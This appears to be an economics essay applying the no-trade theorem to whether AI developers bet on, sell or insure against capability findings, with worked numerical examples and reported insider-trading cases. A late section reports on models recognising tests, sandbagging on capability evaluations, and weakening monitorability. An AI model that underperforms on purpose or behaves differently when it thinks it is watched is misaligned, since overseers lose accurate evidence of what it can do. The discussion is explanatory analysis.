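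The averaging step is needed only because premise 2 is fairly weak. If traders could also write contracts that depended on the signals, and had already exhausted the gains from doing so, *t*\* would itself be a contradiction. *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade* similarly shows that if markets are complete and everyone's partition is common knowledge, the result needs neither risk aversion nor agreement on how to interpret information. Premises 1 and 3 therefore make up for missing contracts, but the argument always needs an efficient initial allocation and common knowledge.

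### A bet with five signals

Milgrom and Stokey use a small example to show why ordinary caution is not enough. In it, θ is either 1 or 2, and there are five possible signals. Ann and Bob agree on the probabilities but have new partitions, so each learns something different about the signal.

| Signal | Probability that it occurs and θ = 1 | Probability that it occurs and θ = 2 | What Ann learns | What Bob learns |
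|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Ann and Bob are both indifferent to risk. Someone proposes a bet in which Bob pays Ann a dollar if θ = 1 and Ann pays Bob a dollar if θ = 2. Each column of probabilities sums to 0.5, so the bet is fair before anyone learns anything. The signal turns out to be 3.

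If they are naive, each looks only at their own information. Ann knows the signal is 3 or 4. The probability of θ = 1 is then (0.05 + 0.15) / 0.30, or 2/3, so she accepts. Bob knows the signal is 2 or 3, so the probability of θ = 2 is also 2/3, and he accepts too. Each expects to win about 33 cents on average, although one can win only what the other loses.

Suppose instead that each considers what they can learn from the other's acceptance. Ann thinks the signal is either 3 or 4. If it is 3, Bob thinks he has a 2/3 chance of winning and will accept. If it is 4, he knows only that it is 4 or 5, which gives him a 5/9 chance of winning, so he will also accept. Ann therefore learns nothing new from his acceptance and takes the bet. Bob reasons the same way about Ann and takes it too.

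They have both stopped too soon. The place to start is with the signals that would make someone refuse outright:

- If the signal is 1, Bob knows it. He has only a 1/5 chance of winning, so he refuses.
- If Ann learns that it is 1 or 2, she should therefore realise that Bob will accept only if it is 2. Her chance of winning would then be 1/4, so she should refuse.
- If the signal is 5, Ann knows it, and she refuses because she too has only a 1/5 chance.
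- If Bob learns that it is 4 or 5, he should realise that Ann will accept only if it is 4. His chance would then be 1/4, so he should refuse.

Ann now knows that Bob refuses if the signal is 4, and Bob knows that Ann refuses if it is 2. The bet can therefore go ahead only if the signal is 3, when each has an even chance of winning. Risk-neutral people do not care whether they make such a bet, and anyone even slightly risk-averse turns it down.

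When Ann and Bob reason only one step ahead, each correctly predicts that the other will accept, but their acceptance is not common knowledge. Ann thinks the signal might be 4. If it were 4, Bob would think it might be 5, and if it were 5, Ann would refuse. They can end up betting because premise 4 fails.

Two AI developers could face the same problem with the million-dollar bet described earlier, on whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Suppose the model belongs to a third company, and each developer has privately tested an early version. One developer concludes from its results that there is a two-thirds chance the model will cross this threshold, and its rival's results point just as strongly the other way. If each considers only its own results, both sign. A more careful negotiator would ask which results would lead the other company to sign. The rival would refuse if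 its tests clearly showed the model crossing the threshold, so its willingness to bet is evidence that the model will fall short. The rival can likewise take the first developer's willingness to bet as evidence that the model will cross it. If their evidence has the same structure as Ann and Bob's, and both companies follow the reasoning to its end, they find that they would both sign only when the evidence is evenly balanced, which gives each an even chance of winning or losing a million dollars.

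The developers can reach this conclusion without showing each other their test results. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models how this can happen in conversation. If two people share the same prior beliefs and their information partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

### Prices can move without trade

Milgrom and Stokey's other two theorems are about markets that operate both before and after the signals arrive. Theorem 2 shows that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades in the second round but the new prices reveal everyone's combined information. The new price of a claim on θ is its old price multiplied by the probability of the combined signals given θ. In the betting example, signal 4 is three times as likely if θ = 1 as if θ = 2, so if it occurred, the price of a claim that pays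 a dollar when θ = 1 would triple relative to one that pays a dollar when θ = 2, and Ann and Bob could both work out that the signal was 4. Theorem 3 adds strict risk aversion and some technical conditions, and covers equilibria in which prices reveal less. Even then, the change in prices "swamps" each trader's own signal, so a trader who has seen the change can forget his signal and be no worse informed. The change also does not depend on the traders' tastes, wealth or prior beliefs, so they can interpret it without knowing these things about each other.

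### Agreement and speculation

Milgrom and Stokey took their definition of common knowledge from Aumann, who used the same kind of averaging to prove that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is *q*₁ and Bob's is *q*₂. Ann's probability is then *q*₁ in each of her groups within *R*, so her probability for the event given *R* is the average of these, which is also *q*₁. The same argument for Bob shows that his is *q*₂. Ann and Bob have the same prior, so they assign the event the same probability given *R*, and *q*₁ = *q*₂.

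Ann and Bob can each know the other's probability and still disagree. In the earlier example with four numbered states, the event could be that the number is 1 or 4. If the number is 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can still disagree because Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

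Aumann also described how people might reach agreement by talking. Two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. If they know that each has made one toss, they can work out each other's result as soon as they exchange these estimates, and both move to 1/2. But someone who tossed the coin four times and got three heads would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may have to exchange estimates several times before they agree.

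Aumann's conclusion is about beliefs, whereas Milgrom and Stokey's is about trade. Their traders can have different priors and can still disagree about θ after the signals arrive, but that disagreement gives them no reason to trade. Aumann thought that the amount of disagreement in the world might be evidence against his assumption of equal priors, but not conclusive evidence, since people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

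Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, reached a similar conclusion about markets. He considered a purely speculative market, in which the traders' gains and losses add up to zero and nobody trades to insure against a risk. The traders have the same priors, are not risk-loving, and can learn from the price. Each trader must expect at least to break even, given their private signal and the price, or they would stay out. If we average over the private signals, each must also expect at least to break even given the price alone. But these expected gains have to add up to zero, so each is zero.

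Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet that it is true. Most of the audience know less about the subject than he does and will not take the bet. Anyone who does take it probably has a counterexample in mind, so the speaker should not offer to bet.

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is more general than Tirole's in that it allows for insurance and differences in prior beliefs, two of the main reasons people might want to trade in such a market. It assumes that earlier trades have already dealt with both. Tirole leaves them out but goes further on stock markets, where people may buy a share because they expect to resell it at a higher price. He found that traders who look only one period ahead can sustain a bubble, but that bubbles disappear if everyone plans over the whole future.

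### Does the theorem assume too much?

The economist David Glasner thinks that the theorem should have made economists doubt its assumptions. Glasner (2021), in *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, points out that the theorem implies that private information is never valuable and that nobody profits from trading on it. Because this is plainly false, he would have welcomed the proof as a *reductio ad absurdum* of rational expectations.

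His objection builds on a problem that Kenneth Arrow raised about how prices change. *Foundations of price dynamics* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) describes a logical gap in the theory of perfect competition, in which people make rational decisions about quantities but no one makes them about prices. According to Glasner, rational expectations hides this gap because it treats every trader as able to calculate the equilibrium price, so the theory doesn't need to explain how information gets into prices. In another post, in his blog's *Archive for the 'No-trade theorem' Category*, he adds that he knows of no theory that derives rational expectations from plausible assumptions. He also doubts that traders can learn as much from price changes as Theorems 2 and 3 suggest, since the same change could have several causes.

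Milgrom and Stokey recognised part of this problem. They end their paper by asking why traders would gather information they cannot profit from, and how information could get into prices if informed traders do not trade. They thought only a model of how prices form could answer these questions, and noted that their theorem would apply to any such model with rational expectations.

Economists have usually responded by adding people who trade for other reasons. Dow and Gorton explain that theorists introduced these "noise traders" to get around the no-trade results. Someone who needs cash for a house, for example, may sell shares whatever she expects the price to do. If buyers cannot tell her from an informed seller, they will sometimes buy from him too. He can then profit from what he knows, and the price can begin to reflect it. On this view the theorem is a useful benchmark because it shows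 that a model of informed trading also needs another motive for trade. But Morris argues that differences in belief are needed to explain how much trading happens on financial markets, and that economists should relax the assumption of common priors. That supports Glasner's view that the standard assumptions describe real markets badly.

His point about price changes is also right about real markets, where incomes, tastes and supplies all change at once. It is weaker within Milgrom and Stokey's model, because the only change between the two rounds of trading is that traders receive new signals.

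The objection matters least for a private bet, because the main theorem does not require a market or visible prices. Two companies considering a bet do not have to calculate an equilibrium price, but they must satisfy premise 4, which is still demanding. In the five-signal example, Ann has to work out that she would refuse if the signal were 5, that Bob would therefore refuse if he learned it was 4 or 5, and that his acceptance must mean it is 3. A careful negotiator could manage that, but would also need to be confident that the other side had done the same.

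## Betting on a finding is different from selling it

The no-trade theorem seems to offer a simple explanation for why developers make so few deals in capability findings:

1. A developer that has tested a model in private knows something that other developers do not.
2. Developers have already made the deals that suit them for other reasons, such as spreading risk, so the test result is the only new reason to deal.
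3. They are rational, none of them enjoys risk for its own sake, and they agree on how to read a test result.
4. If one developer proposes a deal because of its result, the others will suspect that the terms favour whoever knows more, so they will refuse.
5. Developers therefore make few deals in findings.

Points 1 to 4 closely follow Milgrom and Stokey's reasoning and give developers a good reason not to bet with each other. But they are about deals that someone proposes *because of* a finding. They don't rule out a sale, in which the finding itself changes hands. Milgrom and Stokey were writing about people who trade goods, so applying their theorem to AI developers at all is an extrapolation.

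### What counts as a trade

Milgrom and Stokey's definition of a trade covers a bet on the harvest but not the sale of a crop report, because it counts only physical commodities. Nobody in their model can sell a signal.

Suppose a developer pays $5 million for a rival's test report. Only the payment fits the definition, which leaves the buyer $5 million poorer and the seller $5 million richer in every state. No sensible buyer would agree to that trade, but only because the definition leaves out the report the buyer receives.

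The requirement that the parties start from an efficient allocation has the same limit. Two companies may have divided their goods and risks so well that no further exchange of goods could help both, yet one could still save a lot of money by learning what the other knows.

Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Information-based trade*, drop the theorem's premise that traders have no use for information except to trade on it. In their model, an asset's final owner must choose how to use it, which is enough to make trade possible between two rational people who differ only in what they know.

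In their example, an asset is equally likely to be in condition *a* or condition *b*. Its owner must choose between action A, which makes it worth 2 in condition *a* and nothing in *b*, and action B, which makes it worth 1 in *b* and nothing in *a*. The seller and the buyer each get a private signal that is right three times out of four. The buyer offers 0.8 whatever his signal is.

If the seller's signal points to *a*, she expects 1.5 from keeping the asset, so she refuses. If it points to *b*, she would choose B and expect 0.75, so she sells. The buyer learns her signal from her acceptance. If his signal points to *a*, the two cancel out, and he chooses A and expects 1. If his also points to *b*, he is 90% sure of *b*, chooses B and expects 0.9. He gains in both cases, and so does she, because he will sometimes make a better choice than she would have.

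Bond and Eraslan were thinking of assets such as a controlling stake in a company, or a debt that needs restructuring. An unreleased AI model is similar because its owner must decide how heavily to guard it and when to release it. The theorem therefore might not rule out even some deals in which the model is transferred but the finding is not.

### What a finding is worth to a developer

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing an action after learning a fact instead of before. Let *p*(θ) be the buyer's probability for each state, *p*(*x* | θ) the chance of test result *x* in that state, and *u*(*a*, θ) the buyer's payoff from action *a*. The value of the test is

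*V* = Σₓ maxₐ [Σ *p*(θ) *p*(*x* | θ) *u*(*a*, θ)] − maxₐ [Σ *p*(θ) *u*(*a*, θ)],

where the sums in brackets run over θ. In the first term, the buyer picks the best action for each result. In the second, it has to pick one action without seeing any result. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, credit this formula to the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. *V* is never negative, since the buyer can ignore the result, and it is zero if the buyer would do the same thing whatever the result.

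Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model it plans to build will have a dangerous ability. Safeguards cost 10. If the model is dangerous and has no safeguards, the developer loses 100. Another company has a finding that would show whether the model will be dangerous, perhaps because it has already built and tested a very similar one.

Without the finding, leaving the model unguarded has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the developer always pays 10 for safeguards. With the finding, it pays for them only if the model is dangerous, which lowers its expected cost to 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the finding is worth 8. At a price of 5, the buyer expects to gain 3, and the seller gains 5, minus whatever it loses by informing a competitor.

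A bet on the same finding creates no such surplus, because any money one side wins, the other loses. The other company could stake 2 against the developer's 8 that the model will prove dangerous, which are odds that look fair to the uninformed developer. But the offer would reveal the finding, because a company that knew the answer would only bet on the right side. If it instead offered to bet that the model was safe, a careful developer would turn down the bet, skip the safeguards and save 10 without paying for the information. A company with a useful finding would do better to sell it than to reveal it by offering a bet that nobody accepts.

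The value of the finding depends on what the buyer already believes:

| Buyer's initial probability of danger | Expected cost without the finding | Expected cost with it | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 (no safeguards) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 5 (no safeguards) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 (either choice) | 1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 10 (safeguards) | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 (safeguards) | 9 | 1 |

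The best customer for a dangerous-capability finding is a developer that is undecided about adding safeguards to its model. A developer that is almost sure the model is dangerous will pay little for the finding, because it is going to build the safeguards anyway.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers the price. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, the developer that starts at 0.2 will build safeguards after an alarm and skip them otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.22 × 10 for safeguards plus 0.02 × 100 for the dangerous models that slip through, or 4.2, so the test is worth 5.8. A test that never gives a false alarm but misses half of the dangerous models is worth nothing to this developer, because the chance of danger after a clean result is still about 11%, which is high enough to justify safeguards. The same test is worth 2.25 to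 a developer that starts at 0.05, because an alarm would lead it to build safeguards it would otherwise skip.

A seller usually does not know what a buyer believes. In research Bergemann and Ottaviani describe on this problem, the seller earns the most by offering a menu of tests. One test is fully informative, and the menu may also include cheaper, less informative tests for buyers with different worries.

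Selling a test, at a price agreed before anyone sees the result, is also different from selling a particular result. In the original example, a result of "dangerous" is worth nothing to the buyer, which was going to build safeguards anyway, whereas "safe" is worth 10. A company that has already seen the result and charges accordingly would reveal it by naming a price. It would also have a motive to report good news, which makes its report harder for the buyer to trust. Agreeing on the price before the test prevents the price from revealing the result.

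### Information that only helps someone win

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer similarly distinguished information that improves decisions from information that only redistributes wealth. He imagined a community whose only good is corn. Everyone has 100 units now and will later have either 200 units, in state *a*, or 80, in state *b*. They can trade claims on future corn, each of which pays one unit if a particular state occurs. A claim for state *a* costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim for state *b* costs 0.5.

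If only one person learns that *a* is coming, he can sell his 80 worthless claims for state *b* for 40 and use that to buy about 133 more claims for state *a*. He ends up with 333 units of corn instead of 200, but the harvest is no bigger, so the extra corn comes from his neighbours. If everyone learned the news at the same time, prices would adjust and they would all keep what they had. Hirshleifer wrote that "Information is of value only if it can affect action," so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news.

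He then let each person invest one unit of corn now to produce either 25 more units in state *a* or 24 more in state *b*. At the original prices, they all choose *b*. If they all learn that *a* is coming, they switch to *a*, and the community has more corn. But someone who learns this privately does better by still investing for *b* and selling claims to that crop, which he knows will never exist, to people who don't know that *a* is coming.

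By this standard, a capability finding is useful to a developer choosing safeguards. The gain of 8 in the earlier example comes from not building unnecessary safeguards, so the buyer can gain without anyone else losing. If someone only uses the same finding to bet, it transfers money from one bettor to another.

Milgrom and Stokey thought Hirshleifer was wrong about the speculator. Hirshleifer's argument depends on the informed person being such a small part of the market that he can trade at almost unchanged prices. They replied that if traders are rational, a trader with new information is never small, because other people learn from his attempt to trade. The man with the worthless claims would therefore find no buyers. Their criticism rules out the gains from speculation that Hirshleifer described, but not the gains from better decisions, because nobody in their economy can invest.

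Hirshleifer treated reselling information as a separate way to profit. He thought that resale could earn far more than speculation, since a seller is not limited by his own wealth, but that sellers might struggle to prove they knew anything.

### Selling information to speculators

People do sell information to bettors, and the theorem helps to explain when that can work. Bergemann and Ottaviani describe a 1986 model by the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer in which one seller knows something about the value of an asset and many traders can pay to learn it. The seller's problem is that when buyers act on the information, the market price moves, and people who paid nothing can learn from the change. Nobody would pay for the information if the price revealed all of it.

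Such a market therefore needs noise traders, who trade for other reasons. For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if a model passes a certain test, and the model is equally likely to pass or fail. A dealer trades one contract with each of 100 people. Twenty of them know whether the model will pass. The other 80 are betting for fun, and half of them buy while half sell. The dealer cannot tell the two groups apart and competes with other dealers, so it breaks even on average.

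The dealer has to sell at 60 cents and buy at 40 cents. If the model is going to pass, the 20 informed people buy at 60 cents and make 40 cents each, or $8 in total. The 80 casual bettors lose an average of 10 cents each, also $8 in total, and the dealer passes that money to the informed traders.

| People who know the answer, out of 100 | Dealer's selling price | Profit per informed person | Total informed profit |
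|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 50 | $0.75 | $0.25 | $12.50 |
| 90 | $0.95 | $0.05 | $4.50 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |

When every trader is informed, no one can win money from the others, as the theorem suggests. Someone selling the answer would earn most by telling only half of the traders. In Admati and Pfleiderer's more complicated model, the seller may also do best by restricting access or making the information less precise. The seller may even add a different random error to each buyer's copy, so that the errors do not affect the price.

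A developer that uses a finding to choose its safeguards needs none of this. The finding saves it 8 even if ten other developers have the same report, ignoring how they might use it to compete. A shortage of uninformed bettors could stop someone from selling findings to speculators, but it cannot explain why developers do not sell them to each other.

Admati and Pfleiderer later compared selling information with selling a product that uses it, such as shares in a portfolio the seller has chosen. A buyer of the product benefits from the information without seeing it. A company with a capability finding could similarly sell a safeguard designed around it, such as a filter for the relevant requests. The customer would probably learn something from the design, but less than from the test results.

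### Bets that the theorem does cover

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. The Information reports that contracts about AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known platforms. Someone who has seen an unpublished test result and buys a contract on how the model will score is making the kind of bet the theorem covers, and rational people with no other reason to bet would refuse to take the other side.

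Employees of AI companies have nevertheless made such bets. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the story, adds that OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the trades may have had nothing to do with a model's abilities. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Wired also cited an analysis by the data platform Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The platform looked at signs such as account age and bet size. These signs are grounds for suspicion, but an outsider who made a good guess from a new account could show them too.

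In a larger case, US authorities allege that a Google security engineer made more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about Google searches, as ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts the alleged profit at over $1.2 million and calls the allegations "novel". In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The alleged bets were about search data, but someone with early access to capability test results could use the same method.

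Cases like these do not refute the theorem, because the people on the other side of the bets probably do not meet its conditions. Some gamble for fun. Others may overrate their own knowledge or not consider that an insider might be selling to them. Prediction markets also have many customers, so an insider can easily hide among them. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) reports tens of billions of dollars of trading a month on Kalshi and Polymarket.

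Both platforms have courted people with inside information on the theory that their bets are a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. That theory is reasonable if the aim is accurate prices, but in the dealer example more insiders also mean worse prices for everyone else, and casual bettors who notice may leave. By June 2026, Kalshi was planning to ask for employment information before some bets (Washenko, 2026, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*). If that keeps insiders out, the remaining bettors have less reason to worry about betting against someone better informed, though an insider could lie or use a friend's account.

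The same reasoning applies to insiders who buy or sell shares. Hirshleifer's example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly unsuccessfully, to enforce the patent. Whitney could instead have speculated on cotton prices or on land suited to growing cotton, since he knew before anyone else that his machine would affect them. Someone at an AI company who learns that a new model can break into well-defended networks might likewise expect certain security firms' shares to fall. Leaving the law aside, whether that person could profit would depend on other investors buying those shares for their own reasons, such as saving for retirement.

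The theorem should work best for a private bet between two developers. The informed side can't hide among other traders. Each company knows who is proposing the bet and that the other runs its own tests, and neither is likely to be betting for fun. If developers never make such bets, the theorem is a good explanation.

### Insurance and warranties

Insurance policies are contingent contracts too, but the theorem does not rule them out, because people buy insurance to get rid of risk. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has no time to build safeguards and so faces a 0.2 chance of losing 100. An insurer with many unrelated policies might cover the loss for 22. The developer pays 2 more than its expected loss of 20, which may be worth it if losing 100 would ruin the company. The insurer makes a profit on average. Both gain, even if neither has private information. In the theorem's terms,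 the starting allocation was inefficient because the developer carried a risk that the insurer could bear more easily.

Private testing can still prevent the deal. If the developer runs a conclusive test first, it will pay 22 for cover only if it finds the dangerous ability, so the insurer will have to pay out 100 on every policy it sells. An insurer that realises this could ask to see the result, or write the policy before the test. If the test is less conclusive, some risk-averse developers may still want cover after a reassuring result, which can keep the market going.

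Making the finding public does not solve this, because nobody can insure against something that everyone already knows will happen. Hirshleifer showed that in his economy without investment, risk-averse people would pay to delay public news until they had finished trading. With investment, they would have to weigh the lost insurance against the better decisions that early news allows. A developer in this position would want to buy insurance before the finding came out and decide on safeguards afterward. It could do both by buying insurance before testing, provided the policy still gave it a reason to build the safeguards if the test found a danger.

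Suppose a developer offers a warranty that compensates customers if its model causes a certain kind of harm. The developer has tested the model and knows more about it than they do, which would usually make them suspicious of a bet, but here the developer pays if the model turns out to be dangerous. A generous warranty is therefore reassuring, whereas an offer to bet that the model is dangerous would be alarming. The customer also wants to use the model and the developer wants to sell it, so they have a reason to deal that doesn't depend on either knowing more than the other.

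## Which of the theorem's assumptions hold for capability evaluations

Milgrom and Stokey's conclusion depends on all five premises, even for a private bet between two developers. Only risk aversion comes close to holding in this industry, and most of the other premises fail in ways that give developers more reason to make deals.

| Premise | Does it hold among developers? | Effect of its failure on bets and insurance | Effect of its failure on sales and swaps of findings |
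|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Efficient start | No | More reason to insure | Harm to outsiders lowers what a buyer will pay |
| 5. No other use for information | No | Some deals in assets become possible | More reason to buy and swap |
| 3. Concordant beliefs | Often not | More reason to bet | Could go either way |
| 4. Common knowledge of the trade | Roughly, at best | Room for small bets | Doubt can break up deals that would help both sides |
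| 1. Risk aversion | Mostly | A company that likes risk will bet | Little |

### An efficient start

Premise 2 requires that developers had already made every contingent contract that could help one of them without hurting another. They would need a way to trade on every outcome that matters to them. Prediction markets list contracts on AI products, and an insurer can write a policy against a particular loss, but these fall far short of a full set of markets for AI risk. The premise also requires that the contracts were made before anyone had private information. Developers test continually, so there may never have been such a time.

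Missing contracts matter because news can change how useful the existing ones are. Suppose one developer would lose $100 million if its model caused a serious cyberattack, and another would lose the same amount if its model helped to cause an outbreak of disease. The two companies are equally risk-averse, each disaster has a 10% chance, and at most one will happen. The only contract on offer pays out after any AI disaster. Each company would like cover against its own disaster, but if it sold the contract, it would have to pay out just when it had suffered its own loss. Their positions mirror each other, so at any price both want to buy or both want to sell, and they make no deal.

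Then a public test shows that the second company's model cannot help cause an outbreak. The contract will now pay out only after a cyberattack, which would cost the second company nothing, so the second company can sell insurance to the first and both gain. The news has led them to trade even though they agree about every probability. If there had been a separate contract for each disaster, each company would already have covered half of the other's loss, and the news would have given them no reason to trade again.

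Blume, Coury and Easley (2006) showed in *Information, trade and incomplete markets* that the no-trade result depends on complete markets. Without them, information can lead to new trade in all but rare special cases. Milgrom and Stokey had noticed that their risk-averse traders have no reason to bet on a signal when they have a full set of contracts on payoff-relevant facts. If some of those contracts are missing, a bet on the signal can be an imperfect substitute. For example, a developer that cannot insure against its model causing a cyberattack might buy a contract that pays out if the model passes a cyber test.

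Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no contract with any developer. Milgrom and Stokey's standard of efficiency covers only the traders, so developers could in principle share their own risks perfectly and still leave everyone else badly exposed to harm. The public would gain from better safeguards but has no market in which to pay for them.

This gives developers no reason to trade with each other, and it lowers the price they would pay for a finding. In the earlier example, safeguards cost 10, an unguarded dangerous model costs its developer 100, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of danger. If outsiders bore 70 of the 100, the developer would leave the model unguarded, because it would expect to lose only 6. The finding would then be worth 4 to the developer and 18 to the developer and outsiders combined. If outsiders bore more than 90, the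 developer would never build the safeguards and would pay nothing for the finding. This is a possible reason why developers exchange few findings, but it is an ordinary problem of costs falling on third parties and does not depend on the no-trade theorem.

### Fixed payoffs

Premise 5 treats private information as useful only for trading. The best evidence against it is that developers pay for tests at all. Nobody in Milgrom and Stokey's economy would spend months producing private information, but developers do because the results affect which safeguards they build and whom they allow to use a model. Some may test mainly to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers, which are also uses other than trading.

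As in Bond and Eraslan's example, a finding can make an asset worth more to an owner who then uses it better. A finding can also change what its holder can build. If tests show that a new training method has made a model much better at finding software flaws, the developer knows that the method works and may put more computing power into it. A rival might pay a lot for that knowledge, but the developer might refuse to sell at any price the rival would offer, since the rival could use the method to catch up.

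The theorem also does not cover where information comes from. The economist Michael Mandler points out that in classical models people receive information whatever they do, as they do with the weather. In at least as many cases, he argues, someone has to act to find out, as when a firm experiments. A capability finding exists only because somebody ran the test, so sharing it can save work. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $2 million on a trial of whether a common training method makes models better at guiding novices through laboratory work. If one trial would answer the question for both, they could split the cost and save $1 million each. They would save less if their models were so different that a result on one was only weak evidence about the other.

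### Agreement on what a score means

Milgrom and Stokey thought concordant beliefs would arise naturally when a signal is a statistic with objectively determined odds. Medical tests can come close to this, because a laboratory can try a test on thousands of patients whose condition it already knows. Evaluators have no comparable population of frontier models whose abilities are already known. A model can also fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools, too few attempts or unhelpful instructions. A low score therefore partly reflects how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, and a rival may not believe they tried very hard.

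A capability update that METR published on 20 November 2026 shows how much room there is for disagreement. METR gives models a large set of tasks and rates each one by how long people took to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results for publicly available models. The full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to the same capabilities.

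METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but the models did worse on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

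In a more impressive result from the same update, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". One developer might conclude that models still cannot do an important part of AI research, and another that they will soon be able to. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

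Different forecasts do not necessarily violate premise 3, since the two developers may simply have started from different views. The premise fails if they disagree about how scores relate to real ability, and there is plenty of disagreement about that:

- **The scale.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and dropped the assumption that each multiplication of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that took people 2 minutes turned out to be almost as hard for the models as tasks that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
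- **The human times.** A pseudonymous post by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested what happens if METR's estimates of how long people take are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less secure, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At one doubling every four months, that is almost five months of progress in each direction.
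- **The link to real work.** Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that influential forecasts are far too high. The gap could also arise because everyday research is messier than a benchmark, in which case both measurements could be right.

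Better evidence does not always settle such questions. When METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, much of what the company later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. People who share this uncertainty may still have concordant beliefs, but a third company could interpret the same evidence quite differently.

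Models that can recognise a test make low scores even harder to interpret. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may strategically underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when it is testing them, and a model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models in simulations where each worked as a research assistant at an AI company. The models could distinguish tests from real use, and they differed in how readily they suggested, without being prompted, that they might be in a test.

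In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

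The 96% is not a rate of sandbagging, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and still do its best, whatever it concludes. But the figure makes it reasonable for one developer to take a low score at face value and for another to suspect that the model deliberately underperformed.

### When disagreement leads to a bet

Only some disagreements give people a new reason to trade, a point Morris traces to a paper he published in 1994. Under premise 2, two developers who disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous have already made any bet that suits them both. A test result gives them a reason to bet again if they disagree about what it means.

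For a result that everyone can see, Milgrom and Stokey give an exact condition. Suppose the traders are risk-averse, have smooth utility functions and start from an efficient allocation. They will have no reason to trade again if, and only if, they all agree on the ratio

*p*(*x* | θ) / *p*(*x* | θ′)

for every pair of payoff-relevant states θ and θ′. In other words, they must agree on how much more likely the result is in one state than in another.

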